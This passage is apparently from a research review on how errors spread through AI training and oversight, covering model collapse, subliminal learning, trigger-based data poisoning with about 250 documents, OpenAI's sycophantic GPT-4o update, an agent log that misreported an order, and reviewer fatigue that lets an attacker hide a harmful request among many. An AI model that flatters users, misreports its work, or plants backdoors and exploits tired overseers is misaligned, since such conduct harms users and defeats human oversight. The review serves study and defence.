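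Suppose each fit estimates the variance as the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. This estimate is slightly too small on average, because the sample mean lies closer to the samples than the true mean does. Its expected value is 1 − 1/*n* times the variance of the previous curve. After *k* rounds,

E[σₖ²] = (1 − 1/*n*)^*k* σ₀²

With *n* = 100, each round removes 1% of the expected variance, and about 37% is left after 100 rounds. About one person in 370 is originally at least three standard deviations from the mean, but on a curve with 37% of the original variance, only about one in 1.4 million is at least the same distance from the mean. Each fit also adds a random error to the mean. After 100 rounds, the mean is typically about 0.8 of an original standard deviation from the true value.

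Statisticians usually correct the variance estimate by dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n*. The expected variance then stays constant, but the variance in any single run still shrinks towards zero. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1. If the factor is 1.5 in one round and 0.5 in the next, the two factors average 1, but the variance falls to 75% of its starting value. A few runs with very large variance keep the average across runs constant. With *n* = 100, the median variance after 100 rounds is about 36% of the original with the correction and 13% without it. This agrees with *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025), which finds that biased estimates speed up collapse.

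In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024), the standard deviation falls to near zero after roughly *n* rounds, where *n* is the number of samples per round. With a million samples per round, that would take roughly a million rounds. Suresh and colleagues also studied a model that learns only how often each word occurs. In this model, a word that is missing from one round's text gets a frequency of zero and can't return. If a word appears λ times in the original text, the probability that it survives *k* rounds is at least 1 − e^(−λ/*k*). Over 100 rounds, this lower bound is 63% for a word that appears 100 times and 1% for a word that appears once.

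#### From bell curves to language models

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues brought the problem to wide attention in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They distinguish early collapse, in which a model loses rare cases, from late collapse, in which its output bears little resemblance to the original data. Besides the sampling error in the bell-curve example, they say collapse can arise because a model cannot represent the true distribution or because the training procedure fails to find the best version of the model.

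Researchers tested the effect of training a language model on an earlier model's output, using OPT-125m, which has 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on a standard set of texts, had it continue every passage in the set, and fine-tuned the next generation on these continuations. When they kept none of the original text, later generations lost some performance but still learned part of the task. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text, the loss was minor.

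The models' text became more typical over the generations, but it also came to include passages the first model would never have produced. The researchers generated the text with *beam search*, which looks for highly probable continuations, and this may have contributed to the text becoming more typical.

### Keeping the original data

It is extreme to assume that every round discards all earlier data, since old web pages mostly stay online when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two methods, one that replaced the data and one that added each generation's output to all the earlier data.

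They worked out the difference for linear regression, where each model fits a straight-line relationship and then generates noisy data for the next. If each round's data replace the earlier data, the noise from every round adds up, so the expected squared error after *n* rounds is *n* times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, round *i* contributes only 1/*i* of the training set. Its noise shifts the result by only 1/*i* as much, so it adds 1/*i*² times the first model's expected squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, so the total error stays below about 1.64 times that of the first model.

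Accumulating data also makes the training set larger, so Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered a third case, in which each round replaces the previous data with a larger, purely synthetic set. The table gives the error in each case as a multiple of the first model's error.

| Rounds | Replace the data | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
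| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

A growing synthetic set slows the increase but does not stop it, so the benefit of accumulating comes partly from the original data.

Experiments with language models of 9 to 125 million parameters showed the same pattern. The error rose over successive generations when new data replaced the old, and stayed level or fell when the data accumulated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the children's stories used as starting data, so the experiment supports keeping the original data but does not test whether that data needs to be human writing. In a test on photographs of faces, the error still rose with accumulation, though more slowly, and the generated faces lost details such as glasses.

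### How much real data is enough

The later dispute is partly about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found eight definitions across 28 papers. In one image experiment, for example, the error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. The original researchers called this collapse because they counted any increase in error, whereas Gerstgrasser's team didn't call it collapse, because the error had stopped growing. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that developers can readily avoid the catastrophic forms of collapse but should take the loss of rare cases seriously. Two of them also worked on the accumulation paper, so their assessment of it is not independent.

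A bounded error can still be large. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that accumulating too much synthetic data can produce a worse final model than training on real data alone. Such a model may count as collapsed under the definition in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), which compares it with one trained on the same amount of natural data.

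Researchers also disagree about how much real data each round needs. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small, fixed shares are not enough and that more is needed than earlier work implied. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) proves that, for bell curves, the estimates converge on the true values with any fixed share above zero, and even with a share that declines towards zero slowly enough. However, the estimate of the mean converges more slowly as the share gets smaller.

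In the example of heights, a small share of real data can stop the error from growing without limit but still leave it large. Suppose a share *a* of each round's samples is real. These samples pull the estimated mean part of the way back towards the true mean, while each fit adds a new random error. If the spread stays roughly constant, the expected squared error of the mean settles at about 1/(1 − (1 − *a*)²) times that of one fit to real data. That is 1.3 times with half real data, 5.3 times with 10% and about 50 times with 1%.

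Results for *diffusion models*, which generate images by removing noise step by step, also depend on the mixture. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the output stayed stable when 90% of each round's data was fresh. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) reports that some earlier studies found serious harm from a small share of synthetic data, while others found improvement when developers used it judiciously. The simple formulas above also leave out selection, in which developers discard bad output before training on it.

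### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Discarding bad output works only if someone can recognise it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference through lists of numbers that appear to have nothing to do with it. They named this *subliminal learning*. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, such as cats.
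2. The teacher continues lists of random-looking numbers. A filter discards every answer that contains anything else or has the wrong format.
3. A second model, the student, trains on the remaining lists. It starts from the same base model as the teacher but never receives the instruction about cats.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favourite animal.

Cloud's team found that the student often names the teacher's animal. This held for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and for four animals with Qwen2.5-7B. *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (2026) notes that the inherited trait can also be misaligned behaviour, even if the training data contain no example of it. No single list of numbers is wrong in these cases, whereas in the earlier sections someone with the right information could point to the false claim or the faulty line of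 code.

The filter rules out explicit mentions of the animal. Cloud's team also tried students whose starting parameters differed from the teacher's, and found no transfer. If the numbers contained a code that any model could learn, these students should have picked it up too.

Their theory attributes the result to the models' shared starting parameters. A model uses many of the same parameters to choose numbers and to answer questions about animals, so a change that makes it prefer cats can also slightly change its numbers. A student with the same starting parameters can imitate those numbers by changing its parameters in a similar direction, which also makes it prefer cats. The theory does not guarantee that the student's parameters will keep changing in that direction over many training steps.

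#### Does the student need the same starting point?

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested the condition more closely with models of 160 million parameters. For some teacher-student pairs, they changed the starting parameters, the order of the original training data, or both. To account for any effect of training on numbers alone, they trained control students on numbers from a model without the preference. The table gives the share of students that were more likely than every control to name the animal, and the median gain among only those students.

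| What teacher and student shared | Students above every control | Median gain in probability |
|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting parameters only | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared starting point is therefore not necessary, but transfer is usually tiny without it. The effect in the last group is unlikely to be chance, because 5,010 of its students were above every control and chance would produce more than 586 only one time in twenty.

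Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's lists with random ones in which each number occurred as often as it had in the originals. These preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in one family of models and 5% to 36% in another. Part of the signal can therefore be how often the teacher uses each number.

#### A fragile effect, or a common one

Nief and colleagues consider the effect an artefact of *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it leaves the model's own parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. A setting called the rank determines the add-on's size. They found that transfer was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they fine-tuned the whole model. Transfer also depended on the wording around the question. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers when it had the same system prompt as in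 training, but in 12.9% when it had no system prompt. The rate before training was 8.9%.

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute the first finding. When they adjusted the size of the training steps separately for each rank, transfer declined steadily as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with the smallest add-on named the cat 87% of the time, and a fully fine-tuned student did so 3% of the time. But more varied data also strengthened transfer, as did penalties that kept a large add-on's changes small, so the cause does not seem specific to LoRA. Tang and colleagues also obtained transfer with full fine-tuning, though in a much smaller model.

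In these results, the effect depends on training choices, but the choices that strengthen it are ordinary. Feng and colleagues had expected that restricting how far a model can change would limit unwanted influence, but they found that it increased that influence.

Removing the signal is difficult even though it is concentrated in a few places. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) took sequences that a model had written under an owl-loving prompt and measured how much each token's likelihood differed between such prompts and neutral ones. On average, the five largest differences made up 67% of a sequence's total. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) tested several ways to find and remove the responsible data. The most effective one looked for tokens where teachers with different preferences would have written something else, but a developer who does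 not suspect a particular trait won't know which preferences to compare. Methods that don't require this knowledge sometimes worked well, but not consistently.

### Planting a trigger in the training data

In *data poisoning*, an attacker changes training data to influence the finished model. One version creates a *backdoor*, which makes the model misbehave only when its input contains a certain trigger. Ordinary tests can miss a backdoor because they are unlikely to include the trigger.

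Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in earlier work that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make large models harder to poison. Their paper, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, came from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters each. They gave larger models proportionally more text and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places.

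Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. After training, the researchers gave the models new passages with and without the trigger and measured how much the trigger increased the unpredictability of the output. An increase of more than 50 on their scale meant the text was noticeably garbled.

Poisoning with 100 documents failed, but with 250, models of every size tested wrote gibberish after the trigger, with perplexity increases above 200, and still wrote normally without it. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If an attacker had to poison 0.1% of the training data, as previously assumed, the largest model would have required about 155,000 documents of the same length. Souly and colleagues note that larger models see more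 clean text but also need fewer examples to learn from, which may be why the number of poisoned documents required stays roughly constant.

The researchers chose gibberish because it is easy to measure in a model that has had no further training, but the effect is narrow and fairly harmless. In a second experiment, they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. The attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples, not their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor, at a rate that varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poisoned examples.

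The researchers tested a more dangerous effect, complying with harmful requests after a trigger, only by fine-tuning models that had already finished their initial training. The number of poisoned examples mattered most there as well. But an attacker would have to get those examples into the fine-tuning data, perhaps through a contractor, rather than publish them on the web, so the study doesn't establish that 250 web pages could make a finished assistant comply with harmful requests. The evidence that the number of poisoned examples needed stays constant in training from scratch also covers only models of up to 13 billion parameters.

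### When users' approval becomes the goal

Users can change a model's behaviour without meaning to. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI explains what happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

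OpenAI refines its models partly by *reinforcement learning*. A model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, so this signal probably favoured agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

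The new version then looked good in OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released it.

The trial was a poor check on this error because it relied partly on whether users liked an answer at the time, the same kind of evidence the new reward used. It had the same weakness as a model that grades answers to questions it would have got wrong itself. The testers were a more independent source of evidence. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), posted a few days earlier, OpenAI also acknowledged that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

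The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the unintended behavior. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The rollback removed the error from the model but could not undo anything users had already done on the model's advice.

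The account is unusually detailed, but its explanation of the cause is tentative. OpenAI calls it an early assessment and says the changes "may have played a part". The post reports no experiment that retrains the model without the thumbs signal, so how much user feedback contributed is unknown.

### Wrong arithmetic during training

Training can also go wrong even when the data and rewards are sound. In *silent data corruption*, a defective chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error. According to *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), the cause in large training runs is usually a defect that appears only under certain conditions or after long use.

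Developers normally monitor a run through its *loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts its training text. The 2025 study found that corruption can leave the loss almost unchanged while the model's parameters drift from the values that correct hardware would have produced, so a normal loss does not prove that the calculations were correct. The drifted model isn't necessarily worse, since different parameters can predict text equally well.

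Other errors are easier to see. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) found that some faults caused brief spikes in the loss or produced invalid values that spread through later calculations, while others left lasting changes in the parameters. They built a detector for suspicious updates and recomputed the latest training step after each alarm. This effectively limited the damage in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. Repeating a training step is safer than repeating an agent's action, which could send a payment or message twice. However, it may not help if the same defective chip repeats the mistake.

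The effect of a fault also depends on where in a training step it occurs. In each step, the model makes predictions (the forward pass), then works backwards to calculate how to adjust its parameters (the backward pass). In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) planted faults in both passes. In the forward pass, faults caused lasting deviations when they hit the calculations that decide which earlier words the model attends to. In the backward pass, the damage depended mainly on the size of the numbers involved and much less on the fault's location. Protecting the vulnerable calculations kept training close to normal and added 1.65% to 6.76% to the running time. Xia and colleagues tested this on two small models, with 0.6 billion and about 1 billion parameters.

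### Data problems that surface late

Outside experiments, developers usually start from a disappointing result, and its cause may lie in work another team did months earlier. Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, the United States, and East and West African countries about such cases. The practitioners worked in fields where errors have serious consequences, such as health and conservation.

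Sambasivan and colleagues use the term *data cascades* for compounding events that begin with a problem in the data and cause harm later. Suppose one clinic records the size of tumours in millimetres and another in centimetres. A model trained on both clinics' records may still score well if the test data contain the same mixture. The developers may notice the mistake only when a third clinic starts using the model, and by then they may have built other tools on its predictions.

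*Data Cascades in High-Stakes AI*, an anonymous summary of the study, reports that 92% of the practitioners had experienced at least one data cascade and 45.3% had experienced two or more in a single project. It also reports that cascades tend to start early, when people define and collect the data.

The interviews point to an organizational cause that training experiments leave out. Sambasivan and colleagues describe data as the most undervalued part of AI work, and Google Research's *Data Cascades in Machine Learning* adds that the work often involves several roles and teams. Someone who notices an odd measurement may therefore have little incentive to investigate it, or may not know who will use it. The percentages describe only the 53 people interviewed, not the whole industry. They also can't include cascades that nobody has traced back to the data, or harmless data problems that went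 unnoticed.

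## Studies of people working with AI

People affect errors after a model is trained as well as before. They ask the questions, read the answers, approve an agent's actions and repair the damage. Like a software component, a person can introduce an error, pass it on, enlarge it or stop it. But people get tired, and they learn from what they see, so a model's errors can change how its users judge the next case.

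### A bias that grew between people and a model

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) studied how a small human error passed into a model and back to people. Their experiments had 1,401 participants. In the first experiment, 50 people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, for half a second per group, and judged whether the faces in each group were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

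The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these 5,000 judgements. It answered "more sad" 65% of the time on 300 new groups of faces. A network trained on the correct answers was 96% accurate and had almost no bias, so the bias came from the human labels.

The bias grew because the labels were noisy as well as biased. Participants were right only 63% of the time, and a network that cannot predict a person's answer from the faces does best by guessing the more common answer. In the extreme case, where the labels have nothing to do with the faces and 53% of them are "more sad", a network can do no better than answer "more sad" every time, which matches 53% of the labels. When Glickman and Sharot trained a network on such labels, it answered "more sad" every time. When they used correct labels and switched just enough of them to create a 3% bias, the network's bias stayed at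 3%.

Next, 50 new people judged 150 groups of faces without the network and showed no overall bias. For another 300 groups, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could then change their own. They changed it in 33% of the cases where the network disagreed. The answers they gave before seeing the network's also drifted, from 51% "more sad" in the first 50 groups to 61% in the last 50.

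In a human-only version, 50 people studied the first group's answers before judging new faces. They answered "more sad" 55% of the time, which was not significantly different from the first group's rate. Another 50 people then saw these answers in place of the network's, and their own judgements did not drift.

The network gave more biased answers than the people did, but participants may also have trusted it more because it was an AI. To separate these explanations, the researchers misled two further groups of 50 about the source of the answers.

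| Real source | What participants believed | Changed their answer after a disagreement | "More sad" answers, first to last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network | 33% | 50.7% to 61.4% |
| Network | Another person | 17% | 50.5% to 55.3% |
| People | Network | 32% | 49.0% to 54.6% |
| People | Another person | 11% | No significant change |

Both explanations were partly right. Believing that an answer came from an AI made people give way to it about twice as often or more, and people who saw human answers labelled as AI became more biased.

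The network enlarged the bias in this experiment, and the last group of people absorbed only part of it, ending below the network's 65%. The loop ran only once, with no second network trained on the last group's answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the bias would have kept growing. Glickman and Sharot also leave open how long the effect lasts.

In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots went from left to right. They worked with several algorithms, one of which overestimated by 25 percentage points on average. With that algorithm, people's own estimates shifted upward by about 2 points. With an accurate algorithm, their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points. Relative to how much people's answers normally varied, the two algorithms had equal influence, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

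The third experiment used Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator. When the researchers asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% showed White men. Participants picked the most likely financial manager out of six people, before and after looking at some of these pictures. They chose the White man 32% of the time before and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such increase.

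### Do forecasters pick up models' errors?

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) looked for a similar influence outside the laboratory, using data from Metaculus, a website where people estimate the probability of future events. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate the probability of a yes for 568 yes-or-no questions that had already been settled. Each model's error on a question was its probability minus the outcome, which was 1 for yes and 0 for no.

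The correlation between any two models' errors was 0.74 to 0.82. By the formula for the effective number of voters, the three models together count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. The correlation was no lower after Spiro removed questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training.

Some of this correlation may arise only because some events were hard for anyone to predict, as Jo and colleagues argued for test questions. For example, two forecasters who give 50% for every question make identical errors, so their errors have a correlation of 1, but neither forecaster is biased overall if half of the events happen.

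On the human side, Spiro measured the community forecast, a median that gives more weight to recent predictions, and did not observe anyone using a model. For 179 questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, Spiro compared the last forecast before 1 November with the first after 1 February 2023. On average, the forecasts had moved towards the models' answers, but people and models could both have been approaching the truth. After allowing for movement towards the actual outcome, Spiro estimated that the community had moved 2.3% of the distance to the models' answers. The margin of error ran from −2.7% to 7.3%, so the true influence could have been zero.

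This was a weak test. Spiro calculates that it had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. ChatGPT had also been public for just two months when the second period began, and the three models Spiro tested did not exist yet.

The two studies therefore do not conflict. In the dot experiment, people moved about 8% of the way towards the biased algorithm. If half of the Metaculus forecasters had responded that strongly and the rest not at all, the average movement would have been about 4%, which is too small for Spiro's test, as it could reliably detect only effects above 6.3%.

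There are also reasons to expect less influence on Metaculus. Glickman and Sharot's participants saw the algorithm's answer on every trial but not the correct answer. Metaculus forecasters can ignore models, and they eventually find out whether they were right. They were also much more accurate than the models, with an average squared error of 0.084, compared with 0.161 for the best model.

The studies agree that models can take on human errors. On questions settled before ChatGPT's launch, Metaculus forecasters and the three models both overestimated the probability of technology events by 25 percentage points. Across five topics, the sizes of the forecasters' and models' biases had a correlation of 0.87. Spiro concludes that the models probably learned these biases from human writing. The resemblance disappeared on questions settled after the launch, but with only five topics, that change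 could easily be due to chance.

### When a person and an AI do better together

A person who sees a model's answer can correct it, but can also replace a right answer with a wrong one. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, an AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, the paper uses *Hedges' g*, roughly the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the individual results.

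Human-AI pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). Pairs usually beat both when people were better than the AI (*g* = 0.46), but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

Two tasks from an earlier study illustrate the difference. The study used the same design for both, with equally accurate AI systems. The last column is not from the study. It gives the share of cases in which the person, the AI or both would be right if their mistakes were independent.

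| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% | 88% |
| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% | 95% |

The last column shows the figure a person would reach if they always knew whether to trust the AI or themselves. The human-AI pairs came close to it on birds but not on hotel reviews, where people must have overruled the AI too often when it was right. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when the AI is wrong. This judgement usually determined the result, because people made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the analysis.

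The type of task also mattered. Pairs lost accuracy when they chose between fixed options (*g* = −0.27). They seemed to gain when they created something, such as text or an image (*g* = 0.19), but this estimate is based on only 34 results and the true effect could be zero. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference on average.

These experiments ended before most of today's models existed. If models now outperform people on more tasks, giving a person the final say will lower accuracy more often. An organisation may still want a person to decide, for legal or ethical reasons, or because the experiments measured only part of what matters.

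#### Following good advice more than bad

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept an automated system's suggestion even when it is wrong. In *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making*, 21 endoscopists diagnosed lesions in 504 videos of real colonoscopies, with and without advice from an AI. The odds that they gave the diagnosis the AI advised rose by a factor of 3.48 when the advice was correct and 1.85 when it was incorrect. At those ratios, a doctor who would otherwise give a diagnosis half the time would give it 78% of the time after correct advice and 65% of the time after incorrect advice.

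The doctors showed automation bias, since wrong advice influenced them. But correct advice influenced them more, and the doctors and the AI together did better than either alone. A person and an AI working together can stop more errors than they add, even if the AI sometimes misleads the person.

People may need to see results to become this selective. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers in Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis. Only 10 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. The typical study had a single session of about 30 cases and no practice.

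Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. Pairs given explanations but no feedback did worse than the better member alone (*g* = −0.31), while pairs given both tended to do better (*g* = 0.30), though the margin of error included zero. Explanations may help people only once they have learned which ones to believe. But no study in the analysis randomly varied feedback, so the studies that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. Berger and colleagues therefore call for experiments that assign feedback at random.

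Newer work in medicine also points to modest gains. According to *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment*, a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies found that human-AI pairs outperformed both the person alone and the AI alone less often than expected. Clinicians who considered the AI's output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in sequence with it. In a randomised trial, teams of people and AI checked whether cancer patients might qualify for clinical trials. They were as accurate as people who read the records by hand, and much faster.

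### Finding an error in an agent's run

The person who checks an agent's work has to judge a long series of actions as well as an answer. The trace, which records those actions, often contains evidence of an error. In 72% of the failed runs that Wang and colleagues annotated, the trace contradicted the agent's mistaken belief before the run failed.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people notice such evidence. Each of its three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The studies used Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent that lists its steps and shows screenshots of the pages it visits.

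In the first study, participants gave the agent three tasks at once and could intervene. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent could not find the child's price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three reached the right answer.

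Another participant ordered a pizza and two side dishes. The agent's log listed three items in the cart, but the cart on the screen contained two. The participant believed the log and passed the error on as a finished order. Someone who relies on an agent's account of its work can miss an error that is visible in the work itself.

The researchers then tried three ways to summarise a finished run: a flowchart of the steps, a short text with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the list. These figures are rough because each summary was used with different tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had seemed reasonable, but an agent can have a sensible plan and still carry out a step incorrectly.

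In the third study, the researchers built the list into a new interface and compared it with the original layout. Each participant judged four finished answers in each interface, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Original layout | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time to recognise a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

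The difference in accuracy is 2 of 48 judgements. The reported averages imply that participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, so the new one stopped no additional errors. The small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. The new interface also made people faster, and more confident when they accepted wrong answers.

Twelve people are too few to settle which design is better. Participants also had about five minutes per answer and knew they were looking for mistakes. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report that several would not make the same effort in everyday use, so people may miss more errors outside the study.

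### Why more approval requests can catch fewer errors

Many agents pause before a risky action and ask a person to approve it. A *guard*, which can be a set of rules or another model, decides which actions need approval. It might seem safest to send everything to the reviewer, but each request takes some of the reviewer's attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a reviewer whose reliability declines with the number of requests:

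*r*(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − *C*))

Here *r*(ℓ) is the probability that the reviewer recognises a dangerous action at request number ℓ, and *C* is the reviewer's capacity. If *C* is 25, the reviewer recognises every dangerous action in the first 25 requests. The probability then falls by 2 percentage points per request until request 65, and stays at 20% after that.

Suppose an agent takes 100 actions in a day, 10 of which are dangerous, and the dangerous ones are spread evenly among the requests. A selective guard sends 40 actions to the reviewer and misses one dangerous action, while a cautious guard sends all 100.

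1. **Selective guard.** The reviewer is fully reliable for the first 25 requests and averages 84% over the next 15. The average over all 40 is 94%, so the reviewer catches about 8.5 of the 9 dangerous actions.
2. **Cautious guard.** The reviewer is fully reliable for 25 requests, averages 59% over the next 40 and stays at 20% for the last 35. The average over all 100 is 56%, so the reviewer catches about 5.6 of the 10 dangerous actions.

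The cautious guard makes 60 more requests but catches about three fewer dangerous actions. In this model, the number caught depends on how many requests each person reviews. If four reviewers took 25 requests each, they would catch all 10 dangerous actions.

Turan applied the model to 125 actions by a coding agent, such as deleting files or publishing a program. Many were difficult, and 83 of them needed approval or should not have run at all. A language model scored the risk of the actions that simple rules could not settle, and Turan varied the score above which the guard asked for approval.

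| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With a capacity of 25, sending all 125 actions instead of 80 lowers the number of dangerous actions caught from about 48 to 36.

Turan simulated the reviewers in this study with a formula and chose its numbers. The three "personas" who disagreed about which actions were risky were language models. Turan states that the harm from too many requests follows from the assumption that reviewers tire. The simulation cannot show when a real reviewer would start to miss things, and it leaves out recovery after a break and the mistakes that people make when they are fresh.

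#### Evidence from real reviewers

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) analysed 11,429 reviews by 400 people who repeatedly checked code from AI agents. As reviewers gained experience, the share of changes they approved rose by 14.5 percentage points, and they wrote 22% fewer comments on specific lines. In the same projects, approval of human-written code fell over the same period. The typical size of the agents' changes stayed the same, so smaller changes do not explain the rise in approvals.

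The study interprets this as habituation, in which reviewers approve by reflex as their workload grows. The decline in comments fits that explanation, but experienced reviewers may also have learned, correctly, that most of the agents' code was good, or become better at choosing tasks for the agents. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to count the defects that reviewers let through, which the approval rate does not measure.

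Some people stop reviewing agents' requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and found that the approval step contributed to the damage in 105 of them. In 80, the agent ran with automatic approval, which some users choose because a session can otherwise involve hundreds of requests. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever commands the script contains.

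In these cases the user made the error's consequences worse, since a wrong command does no damage until it runs. We can't tell from these reports how often approval fails, because people rarely report requests they handled well. An attacker can also exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one harmful request among many harmless ones.

### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

Fatigue can pass after a rest, but a lost skill takes longer to recover. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents gradually weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Their argument has four steps:

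1. An agent produces plans, messages and tool results faster than a person can read them, and frequently asks for approval.
2. The person starts to rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.
3. Because the agent now does the work, the person gets less practice and loses the knowledge needed to judge it.
4. If developers use approvals as training data, careless approvals reward the agent for work that is easy to approve.

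The third step comes from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for its rare failures. The safety driver who was not watching the road before a fatal automated-car crash in Tempe, Arizona, was similarly unprepared.

The evidence for these steps is uneven. In the browser studies, participants accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable, which directly supports the second step. For the third, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on research into other kinds of automation and early reports from people who use AI. They present the fourth as a potential feedback loop, though OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o update shows that training on users' approval can go wrong. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI* describes a related experiment, published in *Science* in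 2026, in which a model's agreeable answers increased users' trust in it and dependence on it.

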